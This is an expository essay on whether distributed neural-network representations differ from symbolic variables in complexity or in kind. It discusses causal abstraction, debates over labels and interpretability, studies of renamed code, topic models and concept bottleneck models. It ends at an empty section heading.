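# Distributed representations and symbolic variables in neural networks: a difference of complexity or of kind?

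## Symbolic variables, distributed representations and the question between them

Cognitive science and artificial intelligence have long used two kinds of model. A symbolic model stores each concept in its own place, with one slot for whether it is raining and another for whether the sidewalk is wet. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them. Training repeatedly adjusts those connections on examples, which determines what the units respond to. In a trained network, a concept is usually spread across many units, and no part of the network is labeled with it. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, note that both kinds of model appeared at a symposium on information theory on 11 September 1956, when speakers presented a symbolic theorem-proving program and a simulation of neuron-like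 cell assemblies.

The dispute is over whether distributed representations differ from symbolic variables in complexity or in kind. On one view, a trained network is a symbolic model encoded in an inconvenient form, and its variables are hard to identify only because the network is so large. On the other view, the network either has no such variables or represents something that symbolic variables cannot express.

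### A small symbolic model

The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses an example in the style of Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning, with five variables: season, sprinkler, rain, wet and slippery. The season influences the sprinkler and the rain, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Each variable has a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the variables that influence it. For example, "wet" might be yes if the sprinkler is on or it is raining, and no otherwise. To run the model, one sets the season and then computes the other variables in order, from cause to effect.

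One can also intervene on the causal model by setting the sprinkler to on, whatever the season, and running the rest as before. The sidewalk becomes wet and slippery, but rain keeps its value because no arrow leads from the sprinkler to rain.

Such a slot is a *symbolic variable*. It is separate and discrete, and it holds the value of one concept. The word "rain" on it is its *label*, which the computation never uses (random strings would work as well, as the essay points out). The correspondence between the slot and rainfall is its *grounding*. A symbol is *atomic* if it has no meaningful parts. *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* (Blank, Meeden and Marshall, 1992) gives the example of a program that works just as well when the symbol *waiter* is replaced with *xyz* throughout its data, because nothing inside the string matters.

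### Neurons, activation vectors and directions

Each unit of a neural network, or *neuron*, holds a single number, its *activation*. Each connection between neurons has a strength, or *weight*. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988), an article on the study of cognition through such networks, gives the influence of one neuron on another as the activation of the first times the weight of the connection between them. A typical neuron adds up these influences and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons usually come in layers, each feeding the next. The weights determine what the network computes, as a program does in an ordinary computer.

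A layer's *activation vector* is the list of its neurons' activations. A layer of two neurons with activations 2 and 1 has the vector (2, 1), which is also a point on a plane with one axis per neuron. For a layer of a thousand neurons, the vector is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions.

A concept need not lie along one of the axes. A *direction* is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and we can measure how far the activations extend along it. For example, the vector (2, 1) extends along the direction (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If that quantity is high when a picture contains something red and low otherwise, the direction encodes redness. Redness is then a *feature*, which is a concept as represented in the network's activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of arithmetic inside the language model Llama, notes that the individual entries of an activation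 vector often have no interpretable meaning, and that several common methods for finding features compute a feature's value in this way, by projecting the vector onto a line.

### Local and distributed representations

The simplest way to put concepts into a network is to give each its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions of this scheme and its rival. In a *local representation*, each entity has one computing element. In a *distributed representation*, each entity is "a pattern of activity distributed over many computing elements", and each element takes part in representing many different entities. Ten neurons that all fire only for rain meet the first condition but not the second, because nine of them are redundant copies that represent nothing else.

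A network with local representations would be easy to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the color red and another only for a left-facing curve. Trained networks mostly don't look like this. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post on why neurons respond to unrelated things, cites an attempt to have one language model, GPT-4, write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in another, GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases.

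In a distributed scheme, the symbol *waiter* might be a list of numbers, such as Blank and colleagues' example (0.562, −0.891, −0.143, −0.382, 0.966). During processing, the list may change to a nearby one that behaves in much the same way. But replacing it with an arbitrary list of five numbers, as one could replace *waiter* with *xyz* in a symbolic scheme, would give very different results, because the numbers themselves determine what the rest of the network does.

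### Two variables in two neurons

How much does the spreading itself change? Two neurons are enough to find out. Suppose that two variables, a and b, sit in two neurons, one each. This is a local representation. Now turn the whole arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the neurons hold

n1 = (a − b)/√2

n2 = (a + b)/√2

If a = 3 and b = 1, then n1 = 2/√2, about 1.41, and n2 = 4/√2, about 2.83. Because n1 rises when a rises and falls when b rises, you can't tell from n1 alone which of the two changed. Both parts of the 1986 definition now hold, because each variable is represented by both neurons and each neuron helps represent both variables.

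Turning the arrangement back gives

a = (n1 + n2)/√2

b = (n2 − n1)/√2

With the numbers above, this gives 3 and 1 again, and the recovery is exact for every a and b. The variable a lies along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) and b along (−1/√2, 1/√2). These directions are perpendicular, so moving along one doesn't change the value along the other.

Interventions also still work after the rotation. Adding √2 to both neurons raises a from 3 to 5 and leaves b unchanged. Adding √2 to n1 only would raise a by 1 and lower b by 1, so an experimenter who intervenes on one neuron at a time changes both variables at once, even though the network represents them separately. A neuron in the next layer can recover a by giving n1 and n2 a weight of 1/√2 each.

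Spreading a representation across units therefore loses nothing by itself. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls a rotated code a trivial sense of "distributed" and sets it aside, partly because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. The 1986 definition alone cannot settle the dispute, because the rotated pair satisfies it and still translates perfectly.

The example depends on two conditions that a real network may not meet. The first is that no nonlinear function is applied to the neurons' values. With a ReLU on each neuron, a = 1, b = 3 gives n1 = 0 (instead of −1.41) and n2 = 2.83, and a = 0, b = 4 gives the same two values. In both cases only the sum of a and b can be recovered, and no rotation restores the rest. The second condition is that there are as many neurons as variables. When a network holds more features than neurons, which is called superposition, no rotation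 can give each feature its own axis.

Still, simple rotations can reveal symbolic variables in trained networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task from psychology in which a child, an animal or a network sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation within each pair, same or different, matches that of the other pair. The obvious symbolic model has four inputs, variables B1 for "the first two are the same" and B2 for "the last two are the same", and an output that is yes when B1 and B2 agree. An earlier search of a network that had learned the task failed to find groups of neurons that played the roles of B1 and B2. When the researchers rotated a layer between input and output, they found both variables.

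*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) defines the same operation for a layer of any size. A rotation matrix Q turns the activation vector h into z = Qh, and one tests whether z divides into separate blocks for the count, the phase of the task, and everything else. To change the count, one replaces its block with the same block from another input and rotates the result back.

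### What "complexity" and "kind" mean

To be exact, the question has to be about variables that stand for concepts. Otherwise it has a trivial answer. Ordinary computers simulate neural networks all the time, so one can always write a network as a symbolic program by giving every neuron a variable. Smolensky objects that the symbols in such a program stand for activations and weights, not for anything like rain. The question is also separate from the difference between digital and analog machines, since Eliasmith and Bechtel point out that network models almost always use digital representations too.

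Matching outputs is also too weak a test, because two programs can give the same outputs using different variables. Suppose the four objects in the same-or-different task are all zeros or ones. A program can then solve the task by counting the ones and answering yes when the count is even. It agrees with the B1 and B2 model on all sixteen possible inputs, but it has no variable for "the first two are the same". Intervention reveals the difference, since forcing B1 from yes to no flips the B1 and B2 model's answer but can't be done in the counting program.

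Geiger and colleagues build this requirement into their account of what it takes for a system to implement a computation. Call the network L and the symbolic model H. A translation has two parts. One, τ, turns states of the network into values of the symbolic variables. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the symbolic model. For every intervention i that the translation covers, it must hold that

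τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Intervening on the network, letting it run and translating the result with τ must give the same outcome as translating the intervention with ω and letting the symbolic model run. This requirement is the core of *causal abstraction*, the claim that a simple algorithm describes a network because matching interventions on both have matching effects. In the two-neuron example, τ is the rotation back by 45 degrees, and ω translates "add √2 to both neurons" into "raise a by 2". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses the term *alignment map* for the function that re-expresses the neurons as a new set of variables, and requires this function to be reversible so that it discards no information.

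The difference between a trained network and a symbolic model is one of *complexity* if the network can be translated into symbolic variables in a way that preserves its behavior, including under intervention, and the only obstacle is the size of the translation. The difference is one of *kind* if no such translation exists, or if the translation loses something essential.

In 1988, Smolensky described positions close to both answers. He rejected the view that networks merely implement symbolic programs that give an exact and complete account of behavior in terms of concepts. He hypothesized that a complete, formal and precise description is generally tractable only at the level of units, and that descriptions in terms of concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate. The word "tractable" is compatible with both answers. The difference is one of complexity if an exact conceptual description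 exists but is too large to work out, but the case for a difference of kind is much stronger if a conceptual description can only ever be approximate.

Hinton and colleagues warned against treating distributed representations as an alternative to symbolic schemes and preferred to see them as a way of implementing such schemes in parallel hardware. But they also suspected that symbolic descriptions might capture only the coarse features of what the hardware does. They illustrated what such descriptions could miss with a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. The network stores this fact by changing many weights slightly. Because its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the same changes raise its estimate that gorillas like onions, without anyone having written a rule for this. A symbolic scheme with a separate slot for each ape needs an extra mechanism to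 do the same, such as activation that spreads from a concept to its neighbors. Hinton and colleagues admitted that once someone adds that mechanism, the two kinds of system become hard to tell apart.

The question is hard partly because "distributed" covers several properties. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes senses that the philosopher Tim van Gelder separated in 1991: using many units per item, using broadly tuned units that overlap, and storing different items in the same units. It identifies classical symbolic models that fit each sense. Blank and colleagues accordingly place models in a three-dimensional space instead of two categories. One of their examples, the system BoltzCONS, stores the lists and trees of conventional programming in a distributed memory whose contents gradually degrade.

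The contrast between the sprinkler model and a trained network has six parts, and a translation might be easy in one and impossible in another. Only the sprinkler model has *names* on its variables. People made its *choice of concepts*, whereas training produced the network's. They differ in *size*, as the sprinkler model has five variables and a network can have billions of weights or more. Their *storage* differs because the sprinkler model gives each concept a slot, while the network keeps many concepts in the same neurons. *Combination* is how either system builds structured contents out of simpler ones, including binding, or recording who chases whom. *Readout* from the sprinkler model means looking in the slot, but in a network one first has to find the map from activations to variables, which for a and b was a 45-degree rotation.

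## What the names of variables contribute to understanding a model

The sprinkler model is easy to follow partly because someone has given its variables names such as "rain" and "wet", whereas nobody names the neurons of a trained network. Since the names don't affect the computation, perhaps symbolic models only look easier to understand because their creators have told us how to think of each part.

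### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, defended roughly this view in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He argues against the common belief that models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams are easy to interpret while neural networks are not.

The sprinkler model runs the same without its labels, so its mathematics would work equally well for a different subject. In Wentworth's example, the season influences the temperature of a room and how much he exercises, both of these affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how productive he is the next day. The arrows have the same layout as in the sprinkler model, so without labels a reader couldn't tell which of the two subjects the diagram describes.

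Wentworth then defines interpretability as the task of connecting a model's internal symbols and quantities to things outside it. By this definition, finding a neuron that responds robustly to trees would be a good result for a neural network, because we would know what the neuron stands for. The corresponding task for a symbolic model is to work out what a variable stands for without relying on its label, and Wentworth sees no reason why this should be easier. A variable labeled "tree" might track something else, and we are no better able to check it than to check a neuron. He suggests that we are arguably lucky that deep learning is ahead of its rivals, since no one looks at an unlabeled neuron and imagines that they understand it.

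The claim about computation is surely right. By the standard of causal abstraction, a relabeled model is a perfect translation of the original, since every intervention has the same effect under its new name. Missing names therefore can't make a neural network's computation different in kind from a symbolic model's. Whether people would find an unlabeled symbolic model easier to understand than a network is a separate question, and Wentworth's conclusion about it depends on defining interpretability as entirely a matter of grounding.

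### McDermott's attack on suggestive names

Suspicion of labels long predates deep learning. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized his own field's use of them in a polemic, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a note that takes the passage from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, he complained about programmers who give their programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". McDermott thought that a programmer who calls a main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and is most likely to mislead himself. The programmer should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

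Lisp, the main programming language of AI research at the time, automatically generates names like G0034. Wentworth likewise describes the labels in the sprinkler model as suggestively named Lisp tokens.

The two arguments differ in how readable they take a program to be without meaningful names. McDermott argued against inferring a program's abilities from the names in it. His test assumes that an unlabeled program is still somewhat readable, because people have to examine G0034, see what it does and judge whether it deserves a grander name. Wentworth's argument requires the stronger claim that an unlabeled symbolic model is no more readable than a neural network of the same size.

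### Following a computation without knowing its subject

Several readers of Wentworth's essay replied that understanding a model involves more than grounding. One distinguished how a model's parts interact to produce its output from what those parts stand for. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so anyone can trace how it reached a decision, even if nobody has checked that the labels on the questions are accurate.

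The sprinkler model shows how much one can learn by tracing alone. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the sprinkler runs on 20%, independently of the rain. The sidewalk is then wet on 44% of days (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). If we see that it is wet, the probability of rain rises to 0.3/0.44, or about 68%. If we then learn that the sprinkler is on, the probability of rain falls back to 30%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Anyone can derive all of this from a copy of the model with random strings for labels. They would know that the effect has two independent causes and that, once the effect is observed, finding one cause makes the other less likely. They could also predict the outcome of every intervention, but they wouldn't know that the model is about rain.

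There are similar cases in real programs. Another reader pointed out that a programmer can recognize code that computes a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and replace it with a standard routine without knowing what the signal is.

One exchange suggests that the dispute with Wentworth is partly about the word "interpretable". A reader proposed a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels, and called it bad but interpretable because we can tell in advance that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Wentworth replied that he would call it uninterpretable, at least as a tree detector, because green pixels are not trees. Both describe the detector correctly. But if we want to predict how a system will behave, someone who can list its failures in advance seems to understand something important about it.

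### Where the labels come from

Other replies defended the labels. One reader argued that labels come with the data, in deep learning as much as elsewhere, and that removing them turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one. This argument has some merit. In a working version of the sprinkler model, the season might come from a calendar and the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on its valve. The label "sprinkler" would then record how someone measured the variable, which is evidence about its grounding.

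A neural network also has labels of this kind, but only for its inputs and outputs. We know, for example, that its inputs are photographs and that one of its outputs is supposed to mean "tree". The quantities in between have no labels because no one measured them, and these are the quantities that interpretability researchers want to identify. The objection therefore holds for the sprinkler model, in which every variable can be observed, but it would not hold for a symbolic model with thousands of intermediate variables that nobody had ever observed.

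Wentworth argued that variables in large programs drift away from what they supposedly represent, even when engineers write the programs, and that many ordinary bugs can be seen this way. For example, a variable called "number of customers" might actually count accounts in a shop that lets one customer open several. He admitted that for a system of a given size, the problem is much more severe when a training process generates the system. A reader objected that this concession gives up the claim in the title. Wentworth answered that no one can write by hand a symbolic model that does what deep learning does, so the fair comparison is with a symbolic model that would also have to learn its variables.

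### Five unlabeled parameters and five thousand

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepted the main point but thought the title too strong. In his example, a problem takes N unlabeled parameters with deep learning and only M with a symbolic method. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the symbolic model is easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N a quadrillion, it is still easier in some sense, but the difference hardly matters because nobody can interpret either model. Byrnes proposed the more modest title "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

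A small calculation supports him. Suppose we still have the five words from the sprinkler model but have forgotten which variable each belongs to. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to put them back. The arrows rule out nearly all of them, because only the season has no arrow coming in, only "wet" has two coming in, and only "slippery" has none going out. That leaves only "rain" and "sprinkler" to tell apart, which we can do by checking which variable is more often on in summer. With 5,000 variables, the number of ways to put the words back has more than 16,000 digits, and although the arrows would still help, we could not match the words to the variables by inspection.

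The calculation also assumes that we kept the list of words. Without it, "sleep" fits the middle of the diagram as well as "wet" does, even if the model has few variables. A small unlabeled model is easy to trace, but only someone who already has a good idea of what it might be about can easily ground it.

Wentworth was more persuaded by one respondent's argument about structure, which he called decent and at least partially accepted. A causal diagram with probabilities on it is a *Bayes net*, and a separate, well-understood algorithm carries out the inferences, such as the step from a wet sidewalk to a 68% chance of rain. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running such an algorithm on some huge internal Bayes net, the respondent would count this as enormous progress even if every variable remained a mystery. People who build a Bayes net directly know this much about their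 system from the start. Wentworth added that without the inference algorithm, a Bayes net has basically the same structure as a neural network, because both are circuits.

In another exchange in the thread, the participants came close to settling whether the difference is one of complexity or of kind. They agreed that a probabilistic model would be quantitatively easier to interpret than a network for the same system, and that the difference is mostly one of degree if the probabilistic model is itself learned from data.

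### A microprocessor without labels

These arguments concern what a reader could work out in principle. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on a real device, the MOS 6502, which was the processor of the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, of an Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and registers (small stores that hold one number each), and these carry out a program's instructions. Some of the chip's signals are symbolic variables in the plainest sense, such as one whose two values stand for reading from memory and writing to it.

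An earlier project had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor and record everything the chip did. They then studied the simulated chip as neuroscientists study a brain, applying one standard method after another while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They treated these three games as the chip's "behaviors."

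The results looked plausible but were mostly misleading. When they disabled each transistor in turn, they found 1,560 that were necessary for all three games and 186 that were necessary for exactly one. Each transistor helps to perform some simple operation, such as addition, that a given game may or may not need. None is specific to Donkey Kong, although the usual logic of lesion studies would suggest that some are. They also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five they show is directly related to brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.

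Other methods came closer. One tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the part that holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some closely matched the chip's clock, and another matched its read-write signal.

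Jonas and Kording identified those matches by correlating each of the six signals with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose engineers already knew. Without those 25 names, they would have had six curves and no way to tell that one of them was related to memory. So even the best result in the study relied on labels from outside. They remark that a better theory would have helped in the same way, because if they had known that a processor contains adders, they could have searched for them.

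For Wentworth's argument, the experiment is good evidence that people can have complete access to a system made of symbolic variables and still fail to understand it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of labels. Jonas and Kording didn't compare their results with the same methods applied to a smaller chip or with a partial list of names, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the missing labels, the number of transistors, or the choice of methods. The chip was also readable to some people, since the team that photographed it used a mixture of algorithms and human judgment to identify the circuit structures in the images.

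Neuroscientists disagreed about what the study meant for their field. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison of chip and brain "provocative, but misleading", while Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory says it articulates what most thoughtful people already believe. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses the result to question whether anyone can infer the processes behind behavior by examining the parts that carry them out.

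A more specific objection is that Jonas and Kording disabled only one transistor at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, show what this can miss. They used a tiny neural network that plays Space Invaders modestly well, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections made little difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. When they disabled many different combinations of neurons and averaged what each neuron contributed, neuron 0 ranked as the most important. Better experiments might therefore have produced a truer picture of the chip, but we could rank neurons by importance and still not know what any of them stands for.

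Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, would rather test the methods on trained networks, which resemble brains more closely than a chip does. She also warns that researchers studying a system engineers already understand may drift toward the known answer and credit the method for finding it. This makes the failure on the chip more telling, because Jonas and Kording knew the answer and their methods still failed to produce it.

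### Programmers reading renamed code

Studies of programmers come closer to isolating the effect of names, because one can rename the variables in a program without changing anything else. *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017) tested nine professional developers at one company on six short Java methods (named routines) from widely used packages. Each developer had to explain what a method did with its name hidden. One group saw the original variable names. The other group at first saw only the letters a, b, c and so on, and the experimenters then revealed the real names in two stages.

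| Method | Purpose | Original names | Letters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse | reverse part of a list | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| indexOfAny | find the first of several pieces of text | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| substringsBetween | extract the text between two markers | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| repeat | repeat a text | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| replaceChars | replace individual characters | 4.5–10 minutes; half of the answers wrong | 8–12 minutes; all correct |
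| abbreviateMiddle | shorten a text by replacing its middle | one wrong answer; one developer gave up | similar times; all correct |

Names clearly helped with the first three methods, where the differences were statistically significant. In "reverse", the code subtracts 1 from the end position because the range stops just before that position. Everyone who started with letters overlooked what this meant until the experimenters revealed the name "endIndexExclusive". One developer said he had seen the −1 from the start but had not treated it correctly. The name drew his attention to the right line, though it added no information that wasn't already in the code.

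The variable names in "replaceChars" and "abbreviateMiddle" did harm. Two of the four developers who saw the original names in "replaceChars" gave the same wrong answer, that it replaces one piece of text with another, because the names "searchChars" and "replaceChars" suggested this. "abbreviateMiddle" contains a whole number whose name suggests a piece of text. Avidan and Feitelson picked the methods from popular, professionally written code without looking for bad names, and found the problem afterwards. McDermott's worry evidently applies to ordinary variables as well as to claims about understanding.

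With so few people, we can learn little from the individual times. The design also limits what we can conclude about reading code without names. In "reverse" and "indexOfAny", every developer who began with letters reached the right answer only after seeing the names of the method's inputs, so we don't know whether they would have found it without those names. The developers who did better with "replaceChars" had studied the structure of the code before they saw any of its names, which may have protected them.

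Larger studies also show that good names help, within limits. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt had 72 professional developers look for defects in code that used letters, abbreviations or whole words as names. The developers took longer to understand the code when the names were shorter. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found errors of meaning about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. Descriptive names didn't help with syntax errors, which can be found without understanding the program, and they had no clear effect for less experienced developers. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) reports experiments in which different names made no significant difference to how well people could modify the code. It also reports that programmers associate certain letters with certain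 meanings, so even a single-letter name can be informative.

In all of these studies, the supposedly nameless code still contained many names. The developers could see standard commands, variable types and calls to familiar library routines, and they had learned elsewhere what these meant. A neural network has nothing like this between its inputs and outputs, so the studies probably overstate what people could recover from a model with no labels.

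### Language models reading renamed code

Unlike a language model, a person who has worked out what a program does can't read it afresh with different names, which is one reason these experiments stay small. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, gave four models programs from two collections, with and without the original names. ClassEval contains realistic code with long, descriptive names, while LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests, where most names are only a letter or two anyway.

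Asked to summarize the realistic code, every model did worse without the names. The score of GPT-4o fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and that of DeepSeek V3 from 87.7 to 76.7. With its names in place, GPT-4o recognized one program as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. The contest programs suffered much less. GPT-4o fell from 73.4 to 70.1, and Llama 4 Maverick even gained slightly. (GPT-4o also graded the summaries, its own included, so small differences deserve little weight.)

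This fits the distinction between tracing and grounding fairly well. The purpose of a contest program is often visible in its structure. For example, one program turns a text into a palindrome, and a reader who follows the steps will see this whatever the variables are called. But the steps alone don't reveal that a grid of numbers represents a minefield, because that is a fact about the world outside the program.

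But Le and colleagues also asked models to predict what a program would output. Replacing names with placeholders such as "var1" and "var2" lowered accuracy on the first attempt from 85.7% to 76.1% on the realistic code and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the contest code, even though the task requires only tracing, which should not depend on names. Le and colleagues think that the models partly recall familiar programs from the names in them instead of working through the steps. The placeholders may also be easier to mix up than ordinary words.

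Misleading names, by contrast, can lead a model to misjudge what a program does. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in a program either with placeholders or with names from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative and then misleading, and with the borrowed names the models' answers often shifted toward the purpose of the unrelated program. Neither special instructions nor further training removed the effect. It was smaller when the models had to infer a variable's type and the surrounding code made the answer clear. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old, and current ones may well rely less on names.

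Two other studies suggest that this reliance on names is widespread. *CLARC* (2026) tested models that search for C and C++ code, and all of them did much worse without the original names, especially when random names replaced them. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructs readable code from deliberately obscured code. When the obscured code contained plausible but wrong names, the model kept them.

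This matters for neural networks because researchers now use language models to label neurons, as they did with GPT-4 for GPT-2. These labels make a network look more like the sprinkler model, but they don't themselves connect the neurons to the things they name. If a label is plausible but wrong, a person or model that reads it later may well accept it without checking what the neuron responds to.

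## Concepts chosen by people and concepts learned in training

A label for a neuron can also be wrong because people have no word for what the neuron represents. The builders of a neural network choose the data, the layout of the neurons and the measure of error. Training determines the rest, including which concepts the network represents.

### How training selects concepts

Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and an *error function* measures the difference between its output and the correct answer as a single number. Calculus gives the rate at which this number changes as each weight changes. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats with more examples. No step checks whether a neuron represents a category that people use.

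A tiny tree detector shows what can happen. It has two inputs: g is 1 if a photograph contains green pixels, and t is 1 if it contains a trunk. Its output is w1·g + w2·t, which should be 1 for a tree and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone took all the training photographs in summer, so that every tree has both green leaves and a trunk, and nothing else in the photographs has either. The squared error on a tree is

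(1 − w1 − w2)²

and its rate of change with either weight is −2(1 − w1 − w2). If both weights start at zero, they rise together until each is 0.5 and the error is zero. The detector now computes a quantity that is half greenness and half trunk, for which English has no word. It gives 0.5 for a bare tree in winter and 0.5 for a lawn.

Weights of 1 and 0 (green only) or 0 and 1 (trunk only) would also have reached zero error, so only the starting point determined which weights training produced. The choice of the rotated variables a and b was equally arbitrary, since the next layer can undo the rotation without increasing the error. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the difficulty of explaining finished networks to this lack of constraint, since the training objective rewards prediction but not representations that divide into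 meaningful units.

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science, argues in Communications of the ACM that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided. Hill questions why anyone would expect a network that recognizes dogs to contain a node for "wet nose". People may recognize dogs by their gait or the tilt of the head without being able to say so. Hill adds that earlier Western societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and that we would be astonished to find those four in a network.

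That goes too far, because training can also produce human categories. If we add lawns and bare trees to the detector's photographs, only the weights 0 and 1 give zero error, and the detector becomes a trunk detector. Whether a learned concept matches one of ours depends on the data and the task, so we have to check each case.

One reader of Wentworth's essay thought Wentworth had missed that deep learning is hard to read because of the learning, not because of the neural network. On this view, a network would be readable if someone chose the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the weights to match, and causal diagrams are readable because people usually write them by hand. If the reader was right, models with discrete variables should also be hard to read when they learn those variables from data, and networks should become easier to read when people choose their concepts.

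### Topics that a model finds for itself

*Topic models*, a standard tool for exploring large text collections before today's language models, have discrete variables that nobody chose. The user sets only the number of topics, say 50. The model learns a probability for every word in every topic and represents each document as a mixture of topics, with a separate slot for each topic's share. People name a topic afterwards by looking at its most probable words, such as "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting".

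Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether people can make sense of such topics. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. Eight paid workers then tried to find the intruder. In the list dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, apple is easy to find because the other five words belong together, but when a topic has no theme, people can only guess.

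The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Many topics were coherent, but one had "taxis" among its most probable words, alongside "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic.

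Models that predicted unseen text better often had less readable topics. The correlated topic model, which learns which topics tend to occur together, was usually the best predictor. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it ranked the words that appeared in a document 852nd on average out of 15,273, against 930th for the next best model. But workers generally did worst at spotting intruders in its topics. Chang and colleagues admit that the test may explain some of this, since an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. The correlated model also did poorly on a second test, in which workers looked for a topic that didn't belong to a document.

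Learned variables can therefore be hard to interpret even when each has its own slot. The experiment supports the reader's reply to Wentworth, but it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from learning alone, because the models were very small compared with current networks and their topics were still partly interpretable.

### Networks with concepts that people chose

The opposite case is a network that has to use a list of human concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two parts. One part, g, turns the input into a short list of named concepts, with one neuron for each. The other part, f, predicts the answer from that list alone:

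input → g → concepts → f → answer

This requires people to label the training examples with the concepts as well as the answers. In one of their tasks, the network grades arthritis from knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. In the other, it identifies 200 species of bird by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape. A user can intervene on the concepts, as on the sprinkler. For example, a radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a blemish on the image for a bone spur can set the bone spur concept to "no" and see the new grade.

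Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concepts, and in *sequential* training it learns from the values that g predicts. In *joint* training, both parts learn at once to minimize the error on the answer plus λ times the error on each concept. For the birds, λ was 0.01, so an error on an attribute counted for a hundredth as much as an error on the species.

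| Training | Error in x-ray grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Using the human concepts did not make predictions less accurate on the x-rays, where radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The standard network has no attribute neurons, so Koh and colleagues looked for each attribute as a weighted combination of its neurons. These combinations were wrong about the attributes roughly three times as often as the bottleneck models were. The standard network classified birds best, but it had apparently not learned the birders' concepts very well, at least not as directions.

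### When a named neuron carries something else

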